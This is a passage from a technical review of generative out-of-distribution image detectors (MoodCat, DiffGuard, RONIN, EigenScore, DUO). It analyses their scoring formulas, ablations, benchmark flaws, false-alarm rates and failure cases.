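The second sum doesn't contain the synthesis. It measures how far the input's features lie outside the usual directions, and the small variances there give it extra weight. Part of DDR's performance may come from a test of the input alone. KPCA is a detector that measures how poorly a subspace learned from ID features reproduces the input's features. It reached an AUROC of 84.09% on the same datasets without a generator. Its FPR@95 of 61.22% was clearly worse than DDR's, so DDR's synthesis and energy ratio may still help.

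DDR's average AUROC is 8.1 points higher than that of DiffGuard's GDM version. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure, because the two detectors also generate images differently. A cleaner test would apply DISTS and DDR's measures to the same syntheses.

### Training a scorer on wrong labels

Developers can also train a network to compare the two images. MoodCat's conditional binary classifier takes the input, the synthesis and the label, and returns a single score. A projection layer adds a term to the score that measures how well the features of the image pair match a vector learned for that label.

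To train it, Yang and colleagues use the finished generator to redraw each training image twice. One synthesis uses the true label $y$, and the other a random wrong label $y'$. The scorer $C_b$ learns to give the first pair a high score and the second a low one, using the hinge loss:

$$L = \max\left(0,\, 1 - C_b(x, x'_y, y)\right) + \max\left(0,\, 1 + C_b(x, x'_{y'}, y')\right)$$

The loss is zero once the correct pair scores at least 1 and the wrong pair at most −1. If they score 1.4 and −0.3, the correct pair adds nothing and the wrong pair adds 0.7. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the scorer gets wrong or only narrowly right. This training does not use the protected classifier.

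Because the wrong labels are random, the scorer gets little practice with near misses such as "horse" for cattle, which are the difficult cases.

Unlabelled outside images can provide more wrong pairs. Some of these images may show known classes, so Yang and colleagues use a classifier trained on the ID data to predict a label for each image, then pair the image with a random label from the others. If an outside image shows a frog and the classifier recognises it, they never pair it with "frog" as a wrong label. But for true OOD images, this rule excludes the most useful pairings, because the predicted label is the one MoodCat would use at test time.

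Still, the outside images help. The table combines results from the main paper and appendix of Yang and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as ID. The outside images come from Tiny-ImageNet. The last column shows a scorer trained without them, with LPIPS and DISTS added.

| OOD dataset | Trained scorer | Trained scorer, outside images | Trained scorer, LPIPS and DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 86.85% | 91.49% | 92.99% |
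| CIFAR-100 | 89.13% | 91.31% | 89.88% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 89.78% | 93.10% | 90.57% |
| Textures | 87.47% | 94.25% | 94.15% |
| LSUN | 90.15% | 93.55% | 90.61% |
| Places365 | 89.40% | 92.78% | 90.16% |

LPIPS and DISTS add more than six points on house numbers and textures, which look unlike CIFAR-10 photographs, but less than one point on each of the other datasets. MoodCat rejects an image if any of the three scorers flags it, so each extra scorer can also reject more ID images unless the operator loosens the thresholds.

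In a separate ablation on CIFAR-100, the trained scorer alone reached 89.13%, LPIPS with DISTS reached 74.78%, and all three together reached 89.57%. Adding LPIPS and DISTS to the trained scorer therefore improved the result by only 0.44 percentage points.

### What a control without the synthesis would show

Yang and colleagues do not report a control that tests whether the trained scorer uses the synthesis. One such control would train the same network on only the image and the label, again with true and wrong labels. If this network also reached about 89%, MoodCat's generator would add little on this pair and the operator could drop it. If it reached only 75%, for example, most of the trained scorer's advantage over LPIPS and DISTS would depend on the synthesis. A second control could keep the scorer's architecture and replace the synthesis with one made from a different image under the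 same label.

Probability theory gives some reason to take the first outcome seriously. With $K$ classes, the odds that an image and a label form a correct training pair are

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\left(1 - p(y \mid x)\right)/(K - 1)} = \frac{(K - 1)\, p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(y \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that $y$ is the true label, and the denominator is the probability that training draws $y$ as a wrong label. An ideal scorer without the synthesis would therefore need only $p(y \mid x)$, which the softmax is meant to estimate. Adding the synthesis wouldn't change these odds, because MoodCat computes it from the same image and label and a random mask.

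Real scorers are imperfect, and OOD images lie outside their training data. The synthesis may help them recognise a mismatch, for instance by letting them compare two pictures instead of judging whether an image fits the label "frog". It does contain some usable signal, since LPIPS and DISTS reach 74.78% without receiving the label. The trained scorer gains a further 14 points, but it is unknown how much of that gain also depends on the synthesis.

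### RONIN's three comparisons

RONIN compares the image with its label openly, as one part of its score. Let $o$ be the original object, $r$ the repainted object and $y$ the predicted label. The score of Nguyen and colleagues is

$$S_{\mathrm{triplet}} = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(o, y)^{\alpha} \times \mathrm{sim}(o, r)^{\beta}}{\mathrm{sim}(r, y)}$$

with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ by default. Higher values mean the object is more likely to be ID. The two comparisons with the label use OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP that places images and text in a shared feature space, and the comparison between the objects uses SimCLRv2.

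Suppose a photo of a sheep is correctly labelled "sheep". The photo has a similarity of 0.8 to the label and 0.7 to its repainted version, and the repainted version has a similarity of 0.8 to the label. The score is $0.8^2 \times 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.56$. If a photo of a deer is labelled "sheep", its similarities to the label and to the repainted version might both fall to 0.5, while the repainted version, which shows a sheep, still has a similarity of 0.8 to the label. The score is then $0.5^2 \times 0.5 / 0.8$, or about 0.16.

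The denominator adjusts for class names that match even images of their own class poorly. If a real object and its repainted version both have a similarity of only 0.6 to such a name, the two similarities cancel when $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 2$ they cancel only partly, and the direct match between object and label has more influence on the score.

Nguyen and colleagues removed each term in turn and varied the weights, with Pascal VOC as ID. The figures are AUROC percentages.

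| Score | MS-COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 92.31 | 93.10 |
| All three terms, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 2$ | 90.32 | 92.32 |
| All three terms, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$ | 87.75 | 91.43 |
| All three terms, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ | 85.40 | 89.50 |
| Without original and label | 69.72 | 78.53 |
| Without original and repainted object | 86.14 | 90.10 |
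| Without repainted object and label | 89.77 | 91.42 |

Removing the direct comparison between the original object and its label lowers the AUROC by 22.6 points on MS-COCO and 14.6 on OpenImages. Removing the comparison between the original and repainted objects lowers it by only 6.2 and 3.0. Giving that comparison more weight also lowers the AUROC in every case. Nguyen and colleagues used these results to choose the default weights, so the best row may slightly overstate performance on new kinds of objects.

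The repainted object improves the score, but most of the detection seems to come from how well CLIP matches the original object to its label. None of the tested versions uses that match alone, without the two terms that involve the repainted object. The closest comparison is an energy score that also uses CLIP but generates no images. It reached 90.26% on MS-COCO and 91.24% on OpenImages, about two points below RONIN on each.

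## What the benchmarks show

MoodCat, DiffGuard and RONIN were each tested on a different benchmark, so their published scores can't be used to rank the three detectors. However, each paper compares its detector with simpler ones on the same images.

### Two ways to build a test set

The usual benchmark treats one whole dataset as ID and another as OOD. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows the flaw in a popular pairing, with CIFAR-10's test images as ID and Tiny-ImageNet's as OOD. Tiny-ImageNet includes pictures of dogs, which are a CIFAR-10 class. A detector is right to accept these pictures, but the benchmark counts each acceptance as an error. The paper's alternative, SC-OOD, sorts images by what they show instead of which dataset they came from, so the dog pictures count as ID.

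Yang and colleagues tested MoodCat on SC-OOD, where the CIFAR-10 classifier labels 95.02% of the ID images correctly when the OOD images come from CIFAR-100, but only 92.54% when they come from Tiny-ImageNet. The ID images in the second test probably include Tiny-ImageNet pictures of known classes, on which a network trained on CIFAR-10 makes more mistakes.

*OpenOOD* keeps the datasets separate and aims for ones whose classes don't overlap. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues discarded overlapping Tiny-ImageNet images instead of moving them to the ID side. They also added larger tests and a full-spectrum setting, in which corrupted or restyled images of known classes count as ID. Every detector they tried performed very poorly in that setting.

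The new version also changed what "near-OOD" means on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues tested DiffGuard on four datasets that the first version classed as near-OOD, including iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists both as far-OOD in version 1.5, where the near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard and NINCO. DiffGuard's ImageNet results would therefore now count partly as far-OOD results.

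Scores from SC-OOD and OpenOOD aren't comparable even when the dataset names match. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID.

| Detector | Benchmark | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | SC-OOD | 79.65% | 81.65% |
| MoodCat | SC-OOD | 89.88% | 90.57% |
| Energy | OpenOOD | 86.19% | 88.61% |
| DiffGuard | OpenOOD | 89.88% | 91.88% |

MoodCat and DiffGuard have the same AUROC on CIFAR-100, but MoodCat's is 10.2 points higher than the energy score's, and DiffGuard's is only 3.7 points higher. Both papers compute the energy score from a ResNet18, so the 6.5-point difference between its two AUROCs probably comes from how that network was trained or which test images were used. Either could also have affected the results of MoodCat or DiffGuard.

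### MoodCat against scores from the classifier

Yang and colleagues compared MoodCat with the energy score and ODIN, a softmax score that first divides the logits by a constant. None of the three used outside images for training. The table shows average results over six OOD datasets, using figures from the paper and its appendix.

| ID dataset | Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 82.00% | 52.00% |
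| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 83.83% | 50.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoodCat | 91.39% | 38.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 77.98% | 81.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 79.31% | 81.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | MoodCat | 87.47% | 53.69% |

MoodCat leads by about eight points of AUROC on both ID datasets. Its FPR@95 advantage is much larger on CIFAR-100, where more than four in five OOD images are misclassified as ID with the energy score.

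MoodCat's results also vary less from one OOD dataset to another. With CIFAR-10 as ID, its AUROC ranges from 89.88% to 94.15%, while the energy score's ranges from 79.65% to 92.08%. With CIFAR-100 as ID, MoodCat's AUROC ranges from 85.91% to 89.20%. This matters to an operator who can't predict what kind of OOD image will arrive and must plan for the worst case. The energy score still does better in one comparison with CIFAR-10 as ID. At the 95% threshold, it accepts 30.56% of house-number images, against 37.72% for MoodCat, although MoodCat's AUROC there is slightly higher.

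The comparison leaves out detectors based on feature distances, which often outperform those based on logits. In the DiffGuard paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour detector beat the energy score by 3.1 points, so MoodCat's lead over the best simple detector is probably smaller than its lead over the energy score.

Yang and colleagues also tested MoodCat on open-set recognition, a closely related task in which the known and unknown classes can come from the same dataset. They trained it on six CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as unknowns. The images all share the same size, source and style, so a detector can't use those properties to separate known classes from unknown ones. MoodCat reached an AUROC of 89.48%, compared with 83.5% for CVAECapOSR, a detector that combines a class-conditional VAE with a capsule network.

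Two other tests used four known CIFAR-10 classes and drew the unknown ones from CIFAR-100. MoodCat scored 89.36% with 10 unknown classes and 89.23% with 50, while CVAECapOSR scored 88.8% and 88.9%. CVAECapOSR's results varied by almost two points between runs, so these differences are too small to rank the detectors. The six-class result is better evidence that MoodCat responds to what an image shows.

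### When detectors can train on outside images

In SC-OOD's second setting, detectors may also learn from unlabelled images that mix known and unknown classes. UDG, proposed for this setting in the paper that introduced the benchmark, groups the unlabelled images and uses the groups to train the classifier. An older method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on outside images. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny-ImageNet as the source of outside images.

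| OOD dataset | Outlier exposure | UDG | MoodCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.43% | 97.49% | 95.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.22% | 90.98% | 91.45% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 87.65% | 91.91% | 93.34% |
| Textures | 89.56% | 96.44% | 98.69% |
| LSUN | 86.75% | 93.21% | 93.40% |
| Places365 | 87.00% | 92.64% | 92.77% |
| Average | 88.93% | 93.78% | 94.27% |

MoodCat had the best AUROC on the house numbers in SVHN when no detector used outside images, but here both other methods beat it. At the 95% threshold, UDG accepts 13.26% of the house numbers and MoodCat accepts 24.27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that SVHN's flat backgrounds may help the other methods, but MoodCat's largest lead over UDG is on textures, which also look unlike CIFAR-10 photographs. On the remaining datasets except Tiny-ImageNet, MoodCat leads UDG by less than half a point.

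The gap is much wider with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset. MoodCat averages 89.33%, compared with 79.63% for UDG and 78.46% for outlier exposure. Even without outside images, MoodCat averages 87.47%, well above both, although UDG is slightly better on house numbers.

Part of this lead may come from the classifiers. UDG and outlier exposure retrain the classifier, and their versions have 68.51% and 70.49% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 test images. MoodCat uses its classifier unchanged, with 76.65% accuracy. Lower accuracy tends to go with a lower AUROC, as in the earlier tests of softmax confidence. Yang and colleagues also ran UDG with a larger network, WideResNet-28, but its average rose only to 80.22%.

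Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) still use this setting in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argue that earlier methods pick out the unlabelled images that seem ID and wrongly treat all the others as OOD. Their method puts uncertain images into a third group and discards them.

### DiffGuard on its own

On CIFAR-10, DiffGuard's average AUROC is 90.88% over CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Nearest neighbours reach 90.55%, and an ensemble of separately trained classifiers reaches 90.64%. DiffGuard's FPR@95 of 49.08% is slightly worse than the energy score's 48.11%. These differences are too small to justify using a diffusion model on CIFAR-10.

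Gao and colleagues' ImageNet results vary more. The table includes the maximum logit and ViM, which combines the classifier's logits with its features. GDM and LDM are the two versions of DiffGuard, and a plus sign marks a combination of two detectors. Every column except the last shows AUROC as a percentage.

| Detector | Species | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Average | Average FPR@95 |
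|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 72.04 | 90.61 | 89.15 | 41.91 | 73.43 | 73.31 |
| Maximum logit | 72.89 | 91.15 | 89.26 | 40.85 | 73.54 | 72.20 |
| ViM | 70.68 | 88.40 | 89.63 | 70.88 | 79.90 | 73.66 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.38 | 85.12 | 86.45 | 75.37 | 80.83 | 71.70 |
| DiffGuard (LDM) | 65.87 | 75.64 | 73.92 | 68.57 | 71.00 | 84.08 |
| DiffGuard (GDM) | 73.19 | 85.81 | 82.32 | 65.23 | 76.64 | 79.36 |
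| GDM + maximum logit | 75.95 | 93.03 | 90.74 | 65.72 | 81.36 | 57.18 |
| GDM + ViM | 74.48 | 92.50 | 91.11 | 72.42 | 82.63 | 59.67 |
| GDM + nearest neighbours | 77.81 | 90.19 | 87.80 | 75.68 | 82.87 | 63.37 |

Used alone, the better version of DiffGuard averages 76.64%, below both nearest neighbours and ViM. It beats the energy score and the maximum logit on average, but only because of ImageNet-O. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-O as images that models consistently misclassify with high confidence, so scores based on the logits will do badly on it. Over the other three datasets, DiffGuard averages 80.4%, while the four simple scores average between 82.7% and 84.4%.

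On Species, the GDM version of DiffGuard does worse than nearest neighbours in both AUROC (73.19% against 76.38%) and FPR@95 (83.68% against 76.19%). The energy score and the maximum logit also have a lower FPR@95 than DiffGuard. These results, from the paper's own table, contradict Gao and colleagues' statement that the GDM version outperforms every baseline on Species in both metrics. The statement does hold for DiffGuard combined with nearest neighbours.

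### Combining DiffGuard with a simpler score

The combined detector uses the simpler score when that score is clearly high or low, and uses DiffGuard for the cases in between. For example, an operator could accept every image with a nearest-neighbour distance below 0.3 and reject every image above 0.7. The detector would then accept a typical dog at 0.1 and reject a page of text at 0.9 without running DiffGuard. For a fox at 0.5, it would run DiffGuard and decide based on the difference between the image and its synthesis.

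Adding DiffGuard to nearest neighbours raises the average AUROC by 2.0 points and lowers the FPR@95 by 8.3 points. The FPR@95 falls further when DiffGuard is added to ViM (14.0 points) or the maximum logit (15.0 points). This metric depends on images near the 95% threshold, and many of those are the hard cases that the rule sends to DiffGuard.

The clearest result is on iNaturalist, where the maximum logit alone accepts 50.80% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold and DiffGuard alone accepts 71.23%, but together they accept only 30.74%. Combining them couldn't help this much if they made the same mistakes, so DiffGuard detects something that the logits miss, even though it is the weaker detector.

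It is less clear that the second detector has to be a generator. Nearest neighbours do well on Species and ImageNet-O, while the maximum logit does well on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. Choosing the better of these two scores for each dataset would give an average AUROC of 83.0%, slightly above the best combination with DiffGuard. An operator couldn't make that choice without knowing which images to expect, but the result shows how much two scores that need little compute can complement each other. Gao and colleagues don't report the natural control, a combination of two simple scores under their rule.

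On CIFAR-10, the gains are small. Adding the energy score to DiffGuard raises the AUROC from 90.88% to 90.94%, and adding the ensemble raises it to 91.19%.

### RONIN and detectors that use CLIP

Nguyen and colleagues compared RONIN with eleven other detectors. Seven use CLIP to match each object with the known class names, without generating an image. Two others, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, use synthetic images in place of ID training data. The table shows the AUROC of RONIN and the strongest other detectors, with the ID dataset named first.

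| Detector | Pascal VOC, MS-COCO | Pascal VOC, OpenImages | BDD-100k, MS-COCO | BDD-100k, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based energy | 90.26% | 91.24% | 74.49% | 73.09% |
| CLIPN | 85.45% | 89.31% | 92.14% | 85.78% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.52% | 84.62% | 86.58% | 92.75% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.26% | 87.11% | 90.74% | 93.81% |
| RONIN | 92.31% | 93.10% | 92.90% | 91.90% |

RONIN has the highest AUROC on three of the four pairs. On BDD-100k against OpenImages, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours score higher. RONIN's main advantage is that it doesn't fail on any pair. The CLIP-based energy score nearly matches it on Pascal VOC but falls to about 74% on road scenes. CLIPN does well on road scenes against one OOD dataset and less well against the other.

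Nguyen and colleagues used small samples of 200 images from BDD-100k and 400 from each of the other datasets. The number of OOD objects can be even smaller, because RONIN only checks objects that the object detector has found and given a known label. On BDD-100k against OpenImages, most of the published FPR@95 values are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test had only 90 OOD objects. If so, each object changes the FPR@95 by 1.1 points. RONIN's narrow lead over CLIPN on MS-COCO and its narrow loss to Mahalanobis distance on OpenImages could both change with a new sample.

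CLIP-based detectors have also improved. *VisTa* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of context when a detector gives CLIP only a cropped object. VisTa, which generates no images, gives CLIP several versions of the crop, including one with the background blurred, one with the object blurred and one with a red box around the object. It adds their features and compares the sum with text that describes the same changes, such as a photo of a sheep "with a blurred background".

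VisTa's AUROC is 1.0 to 5.9 points higher than RONIN's on all four pairs. On Pascal VOC against OpenImages, VisTa has an AUROC of 97.91% and accepts 9.49% of the OOD objects at the 95% threshold, while RONIN accepts 18.91%. VisTa's tests used a different object detector (Faster R-CNN instead of Deformable-DETR) and may have used different samples, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The results still weaken the case for repainting the object, because careful use of CLIP alone may do as well or better.

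### EigenScore and DUO

Recent work on diffusion models has also found ways to use them without a label or a finished synthesis. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, add noise to an image and measure how uncertain the model is about the clean image behind it. If $D$ is an ideal denoiser trained on ID images and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise, the covariance of the possible clean images is

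$$\Sigma_t = \sigma_t^2\, \nabla D(x_t)$$

The gradient measures how much the denoised image changes when the noisy one changes slightly. At each noise level, EigenScore sums the largest eigenvalues of $\Sigma_t$, which are the variances in the directions of greatest uncertainty. It then standardises these sums using in-distribution images and adds them over several noise levels.

A toy example shows why this can work where reconstruction error fails. Let the ID data again be the values −1 and +1, and let every OOD value be 0. With noise of standard deviation 1, the ideal denoiser returns $\tanh(x_t)$, and the variance of the possible clean values is $1 - \tanh^2(x_t)$. The average squared reconstruction error is 0.45 for ID values and 0.39 for OOD values, but a detector needs the OOD score to be higher. The average variance is 0.45 for ID values and 0.61 for OOD values, because an OOD value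 lies halfway between the two possibilities. Javid and colleagues prove a more general version for ID data on two parallel sheets with OOD data midway between them.

Their detector, DUO, applies the idea inside the denoising network. It changes the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, measures how an intermediate layer responds, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the responses. It then combines this sensitivity with the reconstruction error:

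$$S(x) = \gamma\, z_R(x) + (1 - \gamma)\, z_J(x)$$

Here $z_R$ is the reconstruction error and $z_J$ the sensitivity, both standardised on ID images. DUO also chooses the layer, the noise levels and the weight $\gamma$ without OOD examples. It chooses the layer and the weight using rotated and flipped ID images in place of OOD examples. It chooses the noise levels using unaltered ID images, picking those at which the sensitivity varies least relative to its average. With CIFAR-10 as ID, $\gamma$ is about 0.21, so most of the weight is on the sensitivity. This weighting helps on house numbers, where reconstruction error alone scores 14.8% and sensitivity alone 98.8%.

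Both papers tested all twelve ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The table gives AUROC, with the ID dataset first in each pair. It also includes LMD, an inpainting detector that uses no labels.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 60.1% | 56.9% | 82.1% | 77.1% |
| EigenScore, original paper | 88.4% | 65.2% | 82.5% | 86.9% |
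| EigenScore, DUO paper | 88.0% | 64.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| DUO | 87.6% | 65.7% | 98.6% | 89.7% |

DUO and EigenScore both come close to 90% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 without using any class labels, even in training. LMD's result of about 60% had made it seem unlikely that a detector could do well on this pair without labels. DUO's tests used 500 ID and 500 OOD images per pair, which gives a standard error of about one point here, so the two results are effectively equal.

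Labels seem to matter more when the ID dataset has many classes. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, DUO reaches 65.7%, while MoodCat reaches 85.91% on SC-OOD. The test procedures differ, so the exact gap is unreliable, but 20 points is about three times the difference between the two energy scores on SC-OOD and OpenOOD. When Yang and colleagues removed MoodCat's label, its result on this pair fell to 52.48%.

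### How much results change when others repeat them

EigenScore's average fell from 86.9% in its own paper to 83.8% in the DUO paper, although Shirin Shoushtari is an author of both. The largest drop was on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, from 70.0% to 42.7%. The settings probably explain much of the difference. In the original paper, Shoushtari and colleagues tuned the number of noise levels and the averaging method on a validation set. In their ablations with fixed settings, the average was 83.4% and the CelebA result was 44.8%.

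LMD has a similar discrepancy. Its developers reported 99.2% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while both later papers list 82.1%. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the original and later results differ by less than one percentage point.

These cases make independent tests of DiffGuard and MoodCat important. Shoushtari et al. and Nguyen et al. cite DiffGuard but leave it out of their comparisons, and the DUO paper's baselines include neither method. DiffGuard's lead of 0.33 points over nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 is much smaller than the changes that EigenScore and LMD showed on some pairs. Its combination results on ImageNet, which lower FPR@95 by 8 to 15 points, leave more room for error.

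### Known objects in OOD test sets

A benchmark can count a photograph as OOD because of its dataset label even if the photograph also shows an object from one of the classifier's training classes. Suppose a picture labelled "acorn" also shows a squirrel, and "squirrel" is a training class. The classifier predicts "squirrel", the generator redraws a squirrel, and the detector accepts the image as in-distribution. The benchmark counts this as a missed OOD image, although the prediction was reasonable.

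If a share $c$ of the OOD test images really show known classes, and the detector scores them like other ID images, the measured values are

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - c)\,\mathrm{AUROC} + 0.5\,c, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - c)\,\mathrm{FPR} + 0.95\,c$$

With one image in five affected, a perfect detector would appear to have an AUROC of 90% and an FPR@95 of 19%. The correction is smaller for a weak detector. If the same share of images were affected in DiffGuard's ImageNet tests, the correction would lower its FPR@95 from 79.4% to about 75.5%.

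*In or Out?* (2023) found that many detectors for ImageNet work better than people had thought once these images are removed. The paper introduced NINCO, a replacement test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, with every image checked by hand to exclude known objects. It also found that many combinations of a classifier and a detector fail even on very simple test images, so a good result with one classifier may not carry over to another. This is a concern for DiffGuard, whose ImageNet results all use the same ResNet50.

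Other detectors have also advanced on clean test sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared 21 detectors. The lowest FPR@95 was 16.9% on NINCO, from a version of Mahalanobis distance called Maha++, and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. On 10,000 plant photographs from iNaturalist, ViM reached 1.2%. In the DiffGuard paper, ViM had an FPR@95 of 67.85% on iNaturalist, and the best combination with DiffGuard had 30.74%. The ViM method is the same in both papers, so better classifiers probably account for much of its improvement. DiffGuard might also improve with one of those classifiers, but strong simple detectors can now do better than the ResNet50 results suggest.

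*Fi-ImageNet-1k* introduces a benchmark that takes its OOD images from ImageNet's validation set. The ID images come from the same collection, so differences in source or style give a detector little help. The best detector tested accepts 65.0% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold. A method that compares an image with its predicted label should have its best chance on such a test, but the paper's results don't show whether regeneration would help.

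### Unknown to the classifier, familiar to the generator

Another problem with RONIN's benchmark is that an object can be OOD for the object detector but common in the generator's training data. Deer, for example, are common in the web images used to train Stable Diffusion and CLIP. Nguyen and colleagues consider this an advantage because the extensive pretraining helps both models tell similar classes apart.

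The model's broad knowledge is an advantage for many uses. A wildlife camera will mostly record animals that people have already photographed and named, and the operator has no reason to hide that knowledge from the detector. But the OOD objects in RONIN's tests all come from MS-COCO and OpenImages, two collections of ordinary photographs. The results therefore show how well the model distinguishes familiar things, such as a deer from a sheep, but not how the method would handle a new kind of machine part or a rare disease, for which the web has few captioned pictures.

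The web data also makes some of the comparisons uneven. VOS and SIREN, two of RONIN's baselines, train the object detector on ID images to separate known from unknown objects. RONIN beats both on all four pairs, but its lead may come from the web data as much as from the inpainting. VisTa and the other CLIP-based detectors are a fairer comparison because they also benefit from similar outside data. In the main tests of DUO and EigenScore, by contrast, the diffusion models learned only from ID images.

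### From error rates to alarms

Benchmarks often use similar numbers of ID and OOD images, but in many applications OOD images are rare. Suppose that out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and 9,900 are ID, and that the detector has an FPR@95 of 39%, MoodCat's average on CIFAR-10.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 OOD images | 61 | 39 |
| 9,900 ID images | 495 | 9,405 |

The detector catches 61 of the OOD images, misses 39 and raises 495 false alarms. Only 11% of its 556 alarms are for OOD images. OOD images make up 0.4% of the accepted inputs, down from 1% of all inputs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm and how much harm a missed image does. Some of the false alarms may be for ID images that the classifier got wrong.

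At this threshold, even a detector with an FPR@95 of zero would raise mostly false alarms. It would catch all 100 OOD images but still reject 5% of the ID images, so only 100 of its 595 alarms, or 17%, would be for OOD images. If 10% of the inputs were OOD instead, MoodCat's error rates would give 610 correct alarms and 450 false ones.

An operator who expects few OOD images would need a much more lenient threshold, perhaps one that accepts 99.9% of ID images. That would cut the false alarms from 495 to about 10, but the detector would also miss more OOD images. Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 shows how many it would still catch. To find out, the operator would need a large set of ID images from the application, because only one ID image in a thousand lies beyond the threshold.

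## Failure cases, attacks and running cost

Error rates don't show which images a detector gets wrong, or why. Yang and colleagues show some of MoodCat's mistakes in their appendix, and *Supplementary for DIFFGUARD* shows some of DiffGuard's. The table sorts these examples by the step that seems to have failed.

| Image | Detector | Result | Step at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle labelled "horse" | MoodCat | OOD accepted | Comparison |
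| Foreign content in a small area | DiffGuard | OOD accepted | Comparison |
| A blue frog, or an ostrich with its head down | MoodCat | ID rejected | Generator |
| An object completely covered by the mask | MoodCat | ID rejected | Mask |
| An object at an unusual scale | DiffGuard | ID rejected | Generator |
| Dark or single-colour scenes, such as jellyfish | DiffGuard | ID rejected | Generator |

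### Better generators and better distances

When DiffGuard accepts an OOD image, the generator has followed the label, but the synthesis still looks like the input. A better generator would therefore do little to fix these errors. *Supplementary for DIFFGUARD* suggests using a better distance measure, such as one based on contrastive features.

Averaging the distance over the whole image can hide a small mismatch. Suppose foreign content covers 5% of the picture, with a distance of 0.8 there and 0.1 elsewhere. The average is $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.135$, so the image looks more in-distribution than an ID image with a distance of 0.15 throughout. DiffGuard's LDM version already maps the region that led to the predicted label. Comparing the original and regenerated images only inside that region might help, but Gao and colleagues don't report trying it.

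Cattle labelled "horse" are harder to detect. The distance has to reflect differences in horns and head shape but not in coat colour or pose. Making it more sensitive to every difference would also reject more real horses.

MoodCat probably fails on the blue frog because its generator saw few blue frogs in training, and its 128-number summary of the input may not preserve the colour well enough. A larger summary could preserve more unusual details, but it would also carry more of an out-of-distribution object's appearance into the regenerated image. Training on more varied images would be safer. For the ID images that DiffGuard rejects, its supplement likewise suggests better generative models.

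Mask failures have a simpler remedy, which is to try several masks and take the median distance, as LMD does. If one random mask has a 5% chance of covering the object, the chance that at least two of three independent masks cover it is 0.7%. Using three masks requires three syntheses instead of one.

Some rejections of in-distribution images may not need fixing. According to Yang and colleagues, one such image that MoodCat rejected is so unclear that even people can hardly tell what it shows. An operator may well want a person to look at an image like that.

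Neither set of examples shows how common each cause is. This matters most for DiffGuard on ImageNet, where the LDM version accepts 84% of OOD images at the 95% threshold. Four or five selected pictures can't explain errors on that scale, and some of those pictures show the classifier's mistakes on ID images.

### Blurred and restyled images of known classes

A detector should accept a blurred photograph of a car, because "automobile" is still the right label. Gao and colleagues tested DiffGuard only on semantic shift, so their results don't show whether it would accept the blurred photograph.

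MoodCat's results weakly suggest that a mild change in the source of the ID images doesn't do much harm. Some of the ID images in its Tiny-ImageNet test probably came from a collection that MoodCat hadn't trained on, yet its AUROC was slightly higher there than in the CIFAR-100 test. However, the OOD images also differed between the two tests. Fog, heavy blur or a cartoon style would be a much larger change.

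Qin and colleagues tested their capsule detector on many kinds of corrupted digit, but they counted an image as undetected only if the classifier got it wrong and the detector accepted it. Under blur, the classifier got 10.3% of digits wrong, and 4.1% were both misclassified and accepted, so the detector missed about two in five errors. Under artificial frost, the classifier got 70.6% of digits wrong and the detector missed none of these errors. However, the results don't show how many of the 29.4% classified correctly were rejected, so a detector that rejected every frosted digit would have achieved the same result.

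In *MixDefense*, Yang and colleagues call the rejection of misclassified corrupted images a good side effect. Rejecting corrupted images that the classifier gets right is a more serious problem in a full-spectrum test, which counts shifted images of known classes as in-distribution.

The way each detector works suggests how it might behave:

- MoodCat's generator learned from ordinary CIFAR photographs, so it may redraw a blurred car with sharper edges and more texture. LPIPS and DISTS would register the difference, and MoodCat could reject the car even though the label is right.
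- DiffGuard's inversion stores the blur or haze along with everything else, so unguided denoising would mostly restore it. Label guidance could still add detail that wasn't there.
- RONIN leaves the surroundings visible, and its web-trained generator has probably seen fog, night scenes and drawings. It may therefore repaint a hazy car as another hazy car, and should cope best of the three.

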